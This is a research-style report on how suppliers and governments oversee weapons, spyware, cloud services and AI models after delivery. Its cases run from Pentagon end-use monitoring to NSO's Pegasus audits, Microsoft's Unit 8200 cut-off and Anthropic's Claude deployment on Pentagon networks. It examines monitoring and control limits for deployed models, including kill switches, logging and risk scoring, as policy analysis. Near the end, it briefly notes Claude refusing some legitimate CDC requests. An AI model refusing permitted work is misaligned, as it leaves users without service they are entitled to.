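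The Pentagon rejected GAO's recommendation for clearer guidance on which allegations to record. Officials may well have been right to dismiss the allegations, but if they don't record them, nobody else can check how they decided which were false.

Enhanced monitoring also covered only a small part of what Ukraine received. Lighter, routine checks applied to 91% of the defence articles approved for Ukraine from US military stocks, and the Pentagon generally didn't track these items after delivery. GAO found that the Pentagon had not formally evaluated the wartime rules, though the Pentagon agreed to do so.

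### How the count recovered

The inventories then improved. DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) puts the overdue share at 12%, worth $200 million, by the end of May 2024, even though the total supplied had grown to $2.61 billion. It credits Ukraine's self-reporting and better procedures at the embassy office. The US military departments also sent more serial numbers before shipment, and European Command introduced written procedures and training at the hubs. The United States had also added staff, according to The Intercept.

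More staff, a workable procedure and information from Ukraine made much of the problem manageable, but these changes overlapped, so it's hard to say how much each helped. Some of the fall in the backlog probably came from corrected paperwork. By October 2023 Ukraine was regularly reporting the items it had fired, which allowed officials to mark them as inactive. Still, the backlog fell while the war continued, which suggests that the fighting alone had not caused it.

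Ukraine had good reason to cooperate, because it needed the next delivery and rumours of diversion could weaken American support. State Department officials told the department's Office of Inspector General that the Ukrainian government was forthcoming about who had received equipment, where it was and what the army had lost in battle. They had found no misuse of the equipment their department was responsible for. A government with something to hide could follow the same procedure and send false figures.

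The recovery was weakest for American weapons that other countries sent from their own stocks with the State Department's permission, where Ukraine's cooperation could not help much. DoD OIG found no inventory data for 30% of the enhanced-monitoring items that arrived this way. GAO counted 217 such authorisations, involving more than 26 donors, by April 2024. Pentagon officials often didn't know about a transfer until the weapons reached Ukraine, if they found out at all, because the State and Defense Departments did not share the details consistently.

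Self-reporting would be less useful for model weights than it was for missiles. A ministry could truthfully report that its licensed copy of a model was in the vault while running a second copy elsewhere. Its account of how it used the model would also be unreliable, because an interior ministry that had used it to search journalists' records would have to report itself.

### Israel: fewer records after October 2023

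DoD OIG's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) assessed the same programme in Israel. Noury reported in Defense News that by November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the items under enhanced monitoring, down from 69% before the war that began with Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023. According to The Jerusalem Post, the auditors considered US officials largely compliant before the war, although almost a third of the items lacked records even then.

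The rules still required annual in-person inspections. State Department travel restrictions and a staff shortage at the embassy office prevented many of these visits, and the Israeli military had already sent much of the equipment into the field. The office kept recording Israeli notices of weapons used in combat, but much of its database was out of date, and many entries did not show whether an item was in storage, deployed or impossible to inspect. Officials also told the auditors that they could not track 42 deliveries, containing more than four million munitions, between October 2023 and April 2024.

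The auditors criticised DSCA and US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, for failing to notice the gaps. Neither had much excuse for being unprepared, since DSCA had issued its wartime rule ten months before the Hamas attack and Central Command had struggled with inspections in Iraq between 2013 and 2017.

DoD OIG warned that if adversaries obtained these items, they would have "firsthand access and knowledge of sensitive U.S. weapon systems technology". The auditors stressed that incomplete monitoring did not imply misuse by Israel. Theft of model weights would pose a greater risk, because the thief would get a working model, not just a weapon to take apart and study.

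In a separate review of how Israel had used American weapons, the Biden administration told Congress in May 2024 that it was "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used them in some instances in ways inconsistent with international law, but that wartime conditions made individual cases hard to attribute. A complete inventory would not have shown how the weapons were used. The Intercept reports that the Trump administration dropped the policy behind this review in February 2025.

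DoD OIG made four recommendations, including updating the records and restoring full annual inspections when conditions allow. It closed one before the audit ended. Central Command also agreed to inspect the embassy office, in person or remotely, in fiscal year 2026. Meanwhile, between October 2023 and August 2025, the Pentagon notified Congress of more than $20 billion in arms sales to Israel.

### Yemen: no investigation of unlawful use

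In 2015 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates led a military intervention in Yemen against the Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran. Over the next seven fiscal years, the Pentagon administered at least $54.6 billion in military support to the two countries, mostly weapons and services they bought. GAO's *State and DOD Need Better Information on Civilian Impacts* (2022) looked at whether American officials knew how the two governments used this support.

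Pentagon policy requires embassy offices to report any sign that a buyer is using American items against anything other than legitimate military targets. Neither the office in Saudi Arabia nor the one in the Emirates had filed such a report about Yemen, and the State Department could not show that it had investigated any possible unauthorised use there. Leads were available from a team of UN experts, which since 2018 had published detailed accounts of dozens of coalition airstrikes that killed or injured civilians, including hospital patients, wedding guests and children on buses. The experts thought some of the strikes might amount to war crimes.

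These accounts did not prove that the coalition had used American weapons unlawfully. Investigators would have had to establish whether a particular strike involved an American weapon and whether it broke the law or the terms of sale, since a lawful attack can also kill civilians. GAO concluded that without that work, the State Department did not know whether the coalition had used American weapons in those strikes.

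The failure was partly due to the design of Golden Sentry, which mainly tracks what a buyer holds. The US military mission in Saudi Arabia told GAO that it didn't track whether the Saudis used American equipment in Yemen. It also generally didn't consider past use when preparing new sales. Central Command officials said they didn't know how embassy staff could find out what the weapons had hit. The rules didn't define "misuse". After President Biden promised in 2021 to end support for offensive operations in Yemen, the State Department had to distinguish offensive from defensive weapons but had no specific definition of either.

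American advisers trained Saudi officers but had no access to the Saudi unit that selected targets at short notice. A former State Department adviser thought that strikes on those targets had caused the vast majority of the civilian casualties attributed to the coalition.

The coalition did investigate itself, completing 219 inquiries by March 2021 and presenting 48 of them at press briefings, according to a State Department cable. Its investigators found the coalition responsible for civilian casualties in eight and for damage to civilian property in four. The UN experts were troubled by how often the investigators blamed "technical error" without any apparent change in the coalition's procedures. These inquiries were self-reports about use, and outsiders had much less chance of checking them than of checking a list of serial numbers.

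American officials were more active when the allegation was that equipment had changed hands. In 2020 they investigated claims that the Emirates, which backed local militias in Yemen, had given American armoured vehicles to partners there without US permission. State Department officials said they had resolved the matter, but GAO did not say in its public report whether they had confirmed the transfer. In 2019 and 2020 American officials also investigated an allegation that Saudi Arabia had air-dropped two American anti-tank missiles into Yemen in 2015 and lost control of them. As of October 2021, these two inquiries, both about custody, were the only focused checks that American officials had carried out in either country since the intervention began.

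The State Department disputed GAO's overall conclusion. According to WTOP's *No sign US tracked if its aid was used in Yemen attacks* (2022), the department's comptroller said it had supplied documents showing oversight of American arms in attacks that harmed civilians. GAO replied that the documents did not change its findings. The department had paused two munitions sales to Saudi Arabia over concerns about civilian harm, which shows that officials could act on such concerns without first proving a violation. Both departments agreed to write specific guidance on reporting or investigating unauthorised use.

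## Pegasus spyware: a supplier's right to audit its government customers

Arms inspectors mostly check who has a weapon and where it is, but with spyware it matters more whom the buyer uses it against. NSO Group, an Israeli company, has written a right to check this into its contracts. It licenses its Pegasus spyware to police forces, intelligence agencies and militaries, which use it to collect data secretly from people's phones. In 2021 it had 60 customers in 40 countries. The customers choose the targets and run the system themselves, much as a ministry would run a licensed AI model.

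NSO described its controls in its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021) and *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023). By the second report, it had a strong reason to present them favourably. The US government had blacklisted NSO, a move The Intercept (2023) called an "existential threat" to the company, and NSO had spent $1.5 million on lobbying in one year, largely to get the decision reversed.

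### Vetting, contract limits and the audit log

Before a sale, NSO scores the buyer's country out of 100, using public indices of human rights, press freedom, the rule of law and corruption. In 2021 it raised the minimum score from 20 to 25. It also considers the deal itself, including the agency's mission and the length of the licence. By the end of 2023 it had listed 58 countries it would not sell to, and since 2021 it had rejected about 10% of potential new business on human rights grounds. Israel's defence ministry must also license exports of Pegasus, and has refused several of NSO's applications. But in The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*, Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, a digital rights group, points out that Israel has approved sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Rwanda.

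The standard contract allows customers to use Pegasus only to prevent and investigate serious crime and terrorism. If national law doesn't define these terms, or falls short of international norms, NSO adds its own definitions. In the 2023 version, a threat to national security does not include embarrassment to the government or the exposure of its wrongdoing, so an agency could not easily justify spying on a journalist over an unwelcome story. American arms agreements can be much looser, since their default list of permitted uses includes internal security. NSO's customers must also get written approval for surveillance from an independent authority and tell the company about any misuse they discover.

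Pegasus keeps a log of what each operator does, including identifiers for the phones they target. According to NSO, customers can't alter or delete the log. It stays on the customer's system, and NSO can't view it live. NSO wrote in 2021 that customers were contractually required to provide this information in an investigation, and that refusing to cooperate "shall lead to immediate suspension". Its 2023 wording was softer, saying that NSO could examine the log "with the customer's permission" and that a refusal "can" result in suspension. In practice, the audit right depends on the customer's consent, which NSO can press for by threatening to cut the customer off.

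NSO can carry out that threat remotely. NSO Group described a "kill switch" that shuts down a customer's whole system, which the customer cannot restart. Only NSO can change the settings that enforce the limits in each contract and export licence. For riskier customers, it may also require site visits by its compliance staff or an independent auditor. In a letter published before either report, Amnesty International (2021) complained that it was unclear whether the internal audits promised in NSO's human rights policy had begun, or whether independent auditors would conduct them.

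### What NSO reported about its investigations

| | 2020 | January 2021 to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of possible misuse | 12 | 39 |
| Investigations | 5 | 19 |
| Customers cut off as a result | 1 | 6 |

NSO reported 12 investigations for 2020, but seven ended at a preliminary review because NSO had too little information or the report clearly didn't concern its system. Of the other five, one led NSO to terminate the customer, two led to extra restrictions or safeguards, and two were still open when it published the figures. Of the six customers in the later period, NSO suspended some and terminated others, and it put the lost revenue at $57 million. From 2016 to mid-2021, it disconnected five customers after investigating misuse and dropped five more over human rights concerns. It estimated that this cost it more than $100 million.

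These numbers are substantial for a company with about 60 customers, but they are hard to check because NSO doesn't name its customers, including those it has cut off. NSO also said its compliance work had significantly reduced reports of misuse in 2022 and 2023. The 39 reports in three years average 13 a year, about the same as in 2020, but an unusually large share may have arrived in 2021, when a major leak brought Pegasus worldwide attention.

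In its first report, NSO stated that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of customers' uses of Pegasus over three years. This figure is a poor measure of the real rate of misuse, since people under secret surveillance seldom know enough to complain. According to The Record, NSO's January 2026 report did not give the number of customers the company had refused or dropped.

### What outsiders found

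In the 2021 leak, journalists obtained more than 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had selected for surveillance. Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group* describes how more than 80 reporters worked on the records, which covered at least ten countries, and documented numerous cases of misuse. The selection of a number doesn't prove that an agency hacked the phone, so the investigation also relied on forensic tests. Amnesty's Security Lab examined the phone of Hatice Cengiz, the fiancée of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and found that someone had hacked it a few days after his death. NSO denied that its technology had been used to monitor Khashoggi or the family members named in the reporters' questions.

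The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware. NSO's deputy general counsel gave evidence to it in June 2022, and NSO later hosted some committee members at its headquarters. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, revealed in *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (2026) that one member, Stelios Kouloglou, had Pegasus on his phone while he served on the committee. Citizen Lab could not identify the attackers, who could have seen confidential documents and the committee's deliberations. The hacking took place between October 2022 and March 2023, according to The Pioneer's *EU lawmaker who investigated Pegasus Spyware was also hacked, researchers say* (2026). Clubic's *L'eurodéputé qui enquêtait sur Pegasus était lui-même espionné par Pegasus* (2026) reports that, three years after the inquiry, Europe had not applied the committee's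 recommendations.

Forensic tests can show that a phone was infected without showing which government was responsible. In El Salvador, operators used Pegasus at least 226 times against staff of the news outlet El Faro between June 2020 and November 2021. The journalists sued NSO in California and asked the court to make the company name the client. A judge dismissed the case on 30 September 2026 because the journalists had not shown that it belonged in a Californian court, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*.

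Official confirmation can also take years. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported in January 2022 that Israel's police had installed Pegasus on citizens' phones without oversight. The State Comptroller confirmed the newspaper's findings in January 2026, according to *Pegasus*, Calcalist's index of its coverage.

Serbia shows how misuse can continue after researchers expose it. In February 2025 Amnesty found that two Serbian journalists had been targeted with Pegasus, the third time in two years that it had documented such targeting of Serbian civil society. In 2026 an investigation led by the SHARE Foundation identified at least 14 more targets of advanced spyware in Serbia, including activists and opposition politicians. The foundation called it the country's biggest wave of spyware surveillance yet (Starks, 2026, *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*).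 Not all of these cases involved Pegasus, but *Targeting Democracy* (Citizen Lab, October 2026) found with high confidence that Pegasus had infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the student protests.

### What the WhatsApp lawsuit established

NSO has consistently maintained that only its customers operate Pegasus. WhatsApp challenged this in a lawsuit over the targeting of about 1,400 of its users in 2019, arguing that NSO's own role in developing and deploying Pegasus broke US computer crime law, a similar Californian law and WhatsApp's terms of service. In December 2024 a federal court in California agreed and held NSO liable. The court also sanctioned NSO for withholding evidence it had been ordered to produce, according to EPIC, an American privacy group.

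The judgment is evidence that NSO stayed involved after delivering its product. It is weaker evidence about what NSO knew, because a supplier can run part of a system without knowing why a customer chose a particular person. The claims concerned access to WhatsApp's servers, so the court could find NSO liable without deciding whether each target was a criminal or a journalist.

In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $167.3 million in punitive damages against NSO. That October, Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. NSO has appealed the rulings on liability, damages and the injunction, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). In December 2025 Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal. A year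 later, no public decision on the appeal was known.

NSO won the latest ruling. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold the company in contempt for breaking the injunction. A Meta security engineer had found 23 new accounts with technical signatures that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp gave few details of how he had found them because it feared that spyware companies would learn to avoid detection. On 16 October Hamilton denied the request for lack of "clear and convincing evidence" and wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Anyone checking how a host state uses a model could face the same choice between proving a breach and protecting the method that revealed it.

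### Did the audit right work?

There is some evidence that the audit right worked when NSO used it. In 2020 NSO investigated an allegation, held discussions with the customer, reviewed extensive data, confirmed that the customer had targeted a protected person, and terminated the customer's use of Pegasus. NSO also gave up tens of millions of dollars in revenue, which suggests that its investigations were more than a formality. In OCCRP's *NSO Group Responds*, NSO's lawyers make the same argument, noting that the company has shut down customers' systems several times.

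Other cases ended less clearly. When Human Rights Watch asked about the hacking of one of its employees, NSO replied that it had seen no evidence that an "existing" customer had targeted her number. Human Rights Watch (2022) noted that a former customer could still have been responsible, and that NSO might have relied on incomplete information because its investigations depend on clients' cooperation. The Wire questioned how NSO could have cleared its customers in less than a day after the 2021 leak, since a proper check might require going through all their logs. NSO admits that some investigations fail to establish whether misuse occurred.

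The bigger weakness is that NSO rarely started investigations itself. In 2020, 11 of the 12 cases followed reports from external whistleblowers, the media or campaign groups, and in 2023 NSO wrote that outsiders had recently supplied the "vast majority" of allegations. Microsoft's inquiry into Israeli military use of its cloud also followed press reports. The audit right seems to have helped test accusations about a particular person, but it did little to uncover misuse that outsiders had not noticed. NSO also acknowledged "obvious and serious limits" on what a private company can demand of a sovereign government.

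### Spyware rules as a lesson for AI exports

The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) argues that export controls built around named countries and companies are easy to get around. The think tank's study of the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 found that vendors set up subsidiaries abroad to avoid restrictions at home. The Israeli firm QuaDream, for example, used one to reach European customers. The article argues that AI controls have a similar gap, citing reports that OpenAI and Google supplied services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Chinese companies that the Pentagon lists as likely to have military ties.

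It recommends that governments require disclosure of who owns resellers and customers, track key individuals as they move between companies, screen investment abroad, and coordinate controls with allies. Like Blue Lantern's checks, these measures would mainly help a supplier find out who is buying, which NSO usually knew already. But the movement of vendors across borders affects audits too, because a customer has less to fear from suspension if another company will sell it something similar.

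### Where the comparison with model weights breaks down

Pegasus customers depend on NSO to keep the spyware usable as phones and apps change. NSO told the American court that losing access to just one route, WhatsApp, could "put NSO's entire enterprise at risk", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Suspending service would be a much weaker threat to a government holding model weights, because its copy would keep working.

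NSO also controls part of the customer's system. The kill switch, the locked settings and the protected log all depend on software that the customer can't change, and the kill switch also needs an outside connection to the system. A sealed machine holding model weights on government premises could have similar protections, although an air gap would rule out remote shutdown. If the supplier handed over the weights completely, it would have none of these protections.

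An AI model's logs would also be harder to interpret than Pegasus's. If a journalist's phone appears in a Pegasus log, an investigator can ask for the warrant. A model's log might contain millions of prompts, and a forbidden request can look just like a permitted one, as with the interior ministry that searched journalists' records.

Pegasus can leave traces on its victims' phones, where Amnesty and Citizen Lab can find them without the customer's permission. Apple also warns people it believes spyware operators have targeted. But if a ministry ran a model on records it already held, the people in those records would have no evidence for a forensic laboratory to examine.

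## Microsoft and the Israeli military: learning of misuse from the press

NSO's audit log sat on the customer's premises, so NSO needed the customer's cooperation to read it. A cloud company, by contrast, stores its customers' files on its own machines. In 2025 Microsoft investigated twice whether the Israeli military had misused its Azure cloud. The first review found nothing wrong. The second followed a newspaper investigation and led Microsoft to cut off some services to a unit of the defence ministry, though Microsoft did not look at what the unit had stored.

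### The first review

Microsoft supplies Israel's defence ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation. During the war in Gaza, press reports and Microsoft employees raised concerns that the military was using these products to target civilians. On 15 May 2025 Microsoft (2025) published the results of an internal review and of extra fact-finding by an outside firm. The company said that, after interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents, it had found "no evidence" that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms of service.

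Microsoft wrote that it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers or devices, which it called typical for software of this kind. It also could not see the ministry's work on clouds run by other companies, so its finding rested on reviews that covered neither. Transferred weights would run on the kind of machine that Microsoft said it could not see into.

Microsoft exercised closer control in one instance. In the weeks after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, it gave the Israeli government emergency help to find hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. To decide, it presumably had to know what each request was for. It described this help as limited special access, separate from its ordinary contract with the ministry.

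### The store of intercepted calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that the unit used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence.

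The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it defined as suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to store the calls of the whole population. He met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit then built a separate area of Azure that the unit could use from its bases. The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it may not all have belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said that officers had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also insisted that it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

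How much Microsoft knew is disputed. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 told the company it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. One internal document described daily contact between the two sides. An intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the data was, but could easily guess once the unit told them it had run out of space for audio files.

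Microsoft replied that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. It said Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* reports that, according to the company, nobody had told Nadella what kind of data the unit planned to store. The Israeli military went further, saying Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data, a claim that is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in its own records seven weeks later.

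### Investigating without opening the files

Microsoft announced a second review on 15 August, saying that the Guardian's report contained "additional and precise allegations". It hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which had technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit within the defence ministry. He didn't name the unit, which press reports identified as Unit 8200.

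Smith (2025) wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These contained evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. Microsoft and its lawyers and consultants never opened the ministry's content, according to the company's June 2026 *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

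Smith presented this restraint as a principle. Microsoft promises to protect the privacy of its customers' content, and he reminded employees that the promise has business value because customers need to trust the service. If Microsoft opened one defence ministry's files because a newspaper article alleged abuse, every other government with secrets on Azure would have to assume that Microsoft might open theirs.

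The promise also limited what Microsoft could find out. Billing records can show how much storage a customer uses, in which country, and which AI services it runs, but not whether the files are phone calls or whose calls they are. To learn that, Microsoft had to rely on what its staff had written to one another and on the Guardian, whose sources, Smith acknowledged, "had information we could not access". Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used the disabled services within the terms. Microsoft has not published the ministry's answer.

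But privacy doesn't fully explain why the first review missed the problem, because Microsoft presumably already had many of the same business records in May. The August report gave it a particular unit, a type of file and a country in which to look. Unit 8200's project was also unusually visible in such records, because an archive of that size shows up in storage figures. An interior ministry that switched a model from server records to journalists' emails might use about as much computing as before, so the same kind of record would reveal little. Anthropic's account of what it can see of Claude on Pentagon networks also raises the question of how much a supplier can learn without reading the customer's material.

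Microsoft never stated publicly that the ministry had broken its terms. Associated Press' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the review had found the products were helping to carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians, which is stronger than Smith's wording. Microsoft may have been more direct in private. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* cites a Guardian report that Microsoft told Israeli officials the unit had violated its terms of service. Microsoft needed less proof than WhatsApp did when WhatsApp asked a judge to hold NSO in contempt, because a company that runs a service can suspend it on evidence that might not satisfy a court.

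### What the cut-off achieved

According to Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025), Unit 8200 lost access to Azure's large-scale data processing and AI analysis tools, but Microsoft remained a key supplier to the Israeli military. Microsoft also continued its cybersecurity work for the country.

By then, Microsoft probably no longer had access to the recordings. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* says that up to 8,000 terabytes of data were held in the Netherlands and were quickly moved out of Microsoft's data centre after the August article. Sources thought the data might be going to Amazon's cloud. The article that gave Microsoft its evidence had also alerted the customer, who had seven weeks to respond before Microsoft acted.

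Even so, Microsoft could disable the services on its own because it ran the machines. The unit then had to find somewhere else to store its archive and new tools to analyse it. A supplier that had handed over model weights would have no service to disable.

Withdrawing a service can also disrupt legitimate work. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reports that Microsoft's restrictions are complicating the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the 7 October attacks. He has asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings that are part of the evidence against him.

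In a letter published in Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025), a coalition of rights groups urged Microsoft to go further and suspend all business contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. In December 2025, Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal that the company assess how well its human rights checks work, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026).

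In May 2026, press reports said Microsoft had fired the head of its Israeli business. EFF, an American digital rights group, complained that the public had to infer the connection between the firing and the investigation, and that Microsoft had still not disclosed its full findings or exactly which services it had suspended.

In its June 2026 summary, Microsoft left the findings unchanged and announced five follow-up steps. The company is revising how it reviews national security contracts before signing them, and will revisit its policies when a project or a political situation changes. It is also improving staff training and has opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The fifth step concerns how Microsoft manages the security clearances its employees hold in some foreign countries.

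These steps should help Microsoft ask better questions before a sale and hear from its staff sooner. The reporting channel may be the most useful, given how much some employees apparently knew or could have guessed. But none of the five steps gives Microsoft a new way to check what a customer is doing with its services.

### The Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon

Microsoft was free to act partly because it had an ordinary commercial contract. Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government, including its military, under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 whose reported terms are very different.

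The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which republishes another investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, describes leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents that include a finalised version of the contract. The documents indicate that Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service or the companies change their policies. If either company restricted access, it would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. According to the Finance Ministry's analysis, the government may use any service as it likes, provided it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Google and Amazon reportedly won the contract over Microsoft in part because they were willing to accept these conditions.

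Google knew before it bid that it would have little oversight. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) quotes an internal report from early 2021, which warned that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software and could not restrict what information the defence ministry and the security service moved to the cloud. A consultancy that Google hired to vet the deal recommended withholding AI tools from the military, but The Intercept found in 2022 that Google made its full set of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry. A second internal report, written after Google won the contract, noted that Israel could extend the contract for up to 23 years and that Google had "limited ability" to walk away.

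The internal reports also describe a team of Israeli Google employees with security clearances, whose job includes receiving information from the government that they may not share with the rest of the company. A supplier could therefore have staff who know what a customer is doing and still be unable to act on it.

The contract also makes it harder for foreign courts to investigate without Israel's knowledge. If a court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids the company to tell Israel, the leaked terms require the company to alert Israel through a coded payment. Former US prosecutors told the Guardian that this could breach the companies' duty to keep such orders confidential.

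Both companies denied evading their legal obligations, but neither answered when asked whether it had ever sent such a signal. Google maintains that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract, and that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified work relevant to weapons or intelligence. But contract documents and an email seen by The Intercept (2024) show that Nimbus runs on "adjusted" terms agreed between Google and the government, though it is unclear how these differ from the usual ones. Amazon said it cannot see its customers' workloads.

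Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law is baseless. It confirmed that both companies have "stringent contractual obligations" to protect Israel's vital interests, but would not discuss the terms. The contract is confidential, so the public account of it is based on leaks.

Some observers have taken Microsoft's decision as proof that suppliers can act if they want to. EFF argued that Google and Amazon could no longer pretend that meaningful action was impossible. But if the leaked terms are accurate, the two companies would face heavy penalties for doing what Microsoft did.

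The Jerusalem Post blamed negligence for the storage of Unit 8200's data abroad under a standard contract, which made it easy for Microsoft to end the service. Nimbus keeps most data on servers in Israel and sends disputes to arbitration, although most of its AI processing still takes place abroad. The newspaper considered Israel still vulnerable because it has no sovereign cloud with its own language models, so a foreign company could cut off services the country depends on. Other governments could draw the same conclusion from Microsoft's decision and ask for Nimbus-style terms or their own copy of the weights.

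## Claude and ChatGPT on Pentagon networks: what the companies say they can see

Microsoft could have opened the Israeli military's files, but it had promised its customers that it wouldn't. On a closed military network, the supplier may not have access to any files. The fullest public account of this comes from a dispute between Anthropic, an American company, and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. No weights went to a foreign government, but the two sides fought in court over what Anthropic could see and control after delivering its Claude models, and company executives gave sworn statements on the subject. Just as Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department and described a much larger role for itself.

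### Two limits Anthropic would not drop

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on platforms that Anthropic's partners provide. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic has said that agencies use Claude for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

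Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision.

That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI can do with information about Americans when they wrote existing surveillance law.

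On the afternoon of 27 February 2026, the deadline Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had set, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but told the company to keep serving the military for up to six months. The Pentagon formally designated the company a risk on 3 March, under two laws. It also cancelled the $200 million agreement, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026).

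Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission. Its court filings soon showed that it could know little about those missions.

### What Anthropic could see

On 20 March, Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, responded to the charge that the company might tamper with Claude during a war. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes his declaration that Anthropic had never been able to stop Claude from working, change how it functions or shut off access. A month later, Anthropic set out the same position at length in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court.

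According to these filings, Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude. It can't read the Pentagon's prompts or operate the monitoring software around the model. Claude Gov includes a tool that gives prompts a risk score and records it inside the network, but the tool can't block requests. The scores might help reveal misuse, but Anthropic can't see them.

Anthropic cannot switch Claude off from outside because it has "no back door or remote kill switch", unlike NSO with its spyware. It also can't patch a deployed model the way software companies patch their programs, so it has to train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real work, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests. Anthropic's engineers with security clearances can work on a deployed model only if the Pentagon gives them access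 and oversees their work.

Only the contract and the refusals that Anthropic trains into the model restrain what the Pentagon does with Claude. The California court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

Anthropic had an interest in saying it had no control over deployed models, because that made it harder to portray as a saboteur. But the Pentagon, which controlled the networks and wanted to win the case, was well placed to contradict the company. In California, the Pentagon offered no evidence that Anthropic could reach a deployed model, and the court treated the company's inability to do so as undisputed.

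Anthropic sometimes heard about particular uses. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Users have a reason to complain when a model refuses a legitimate request, but not when it carries out a forbidden one.

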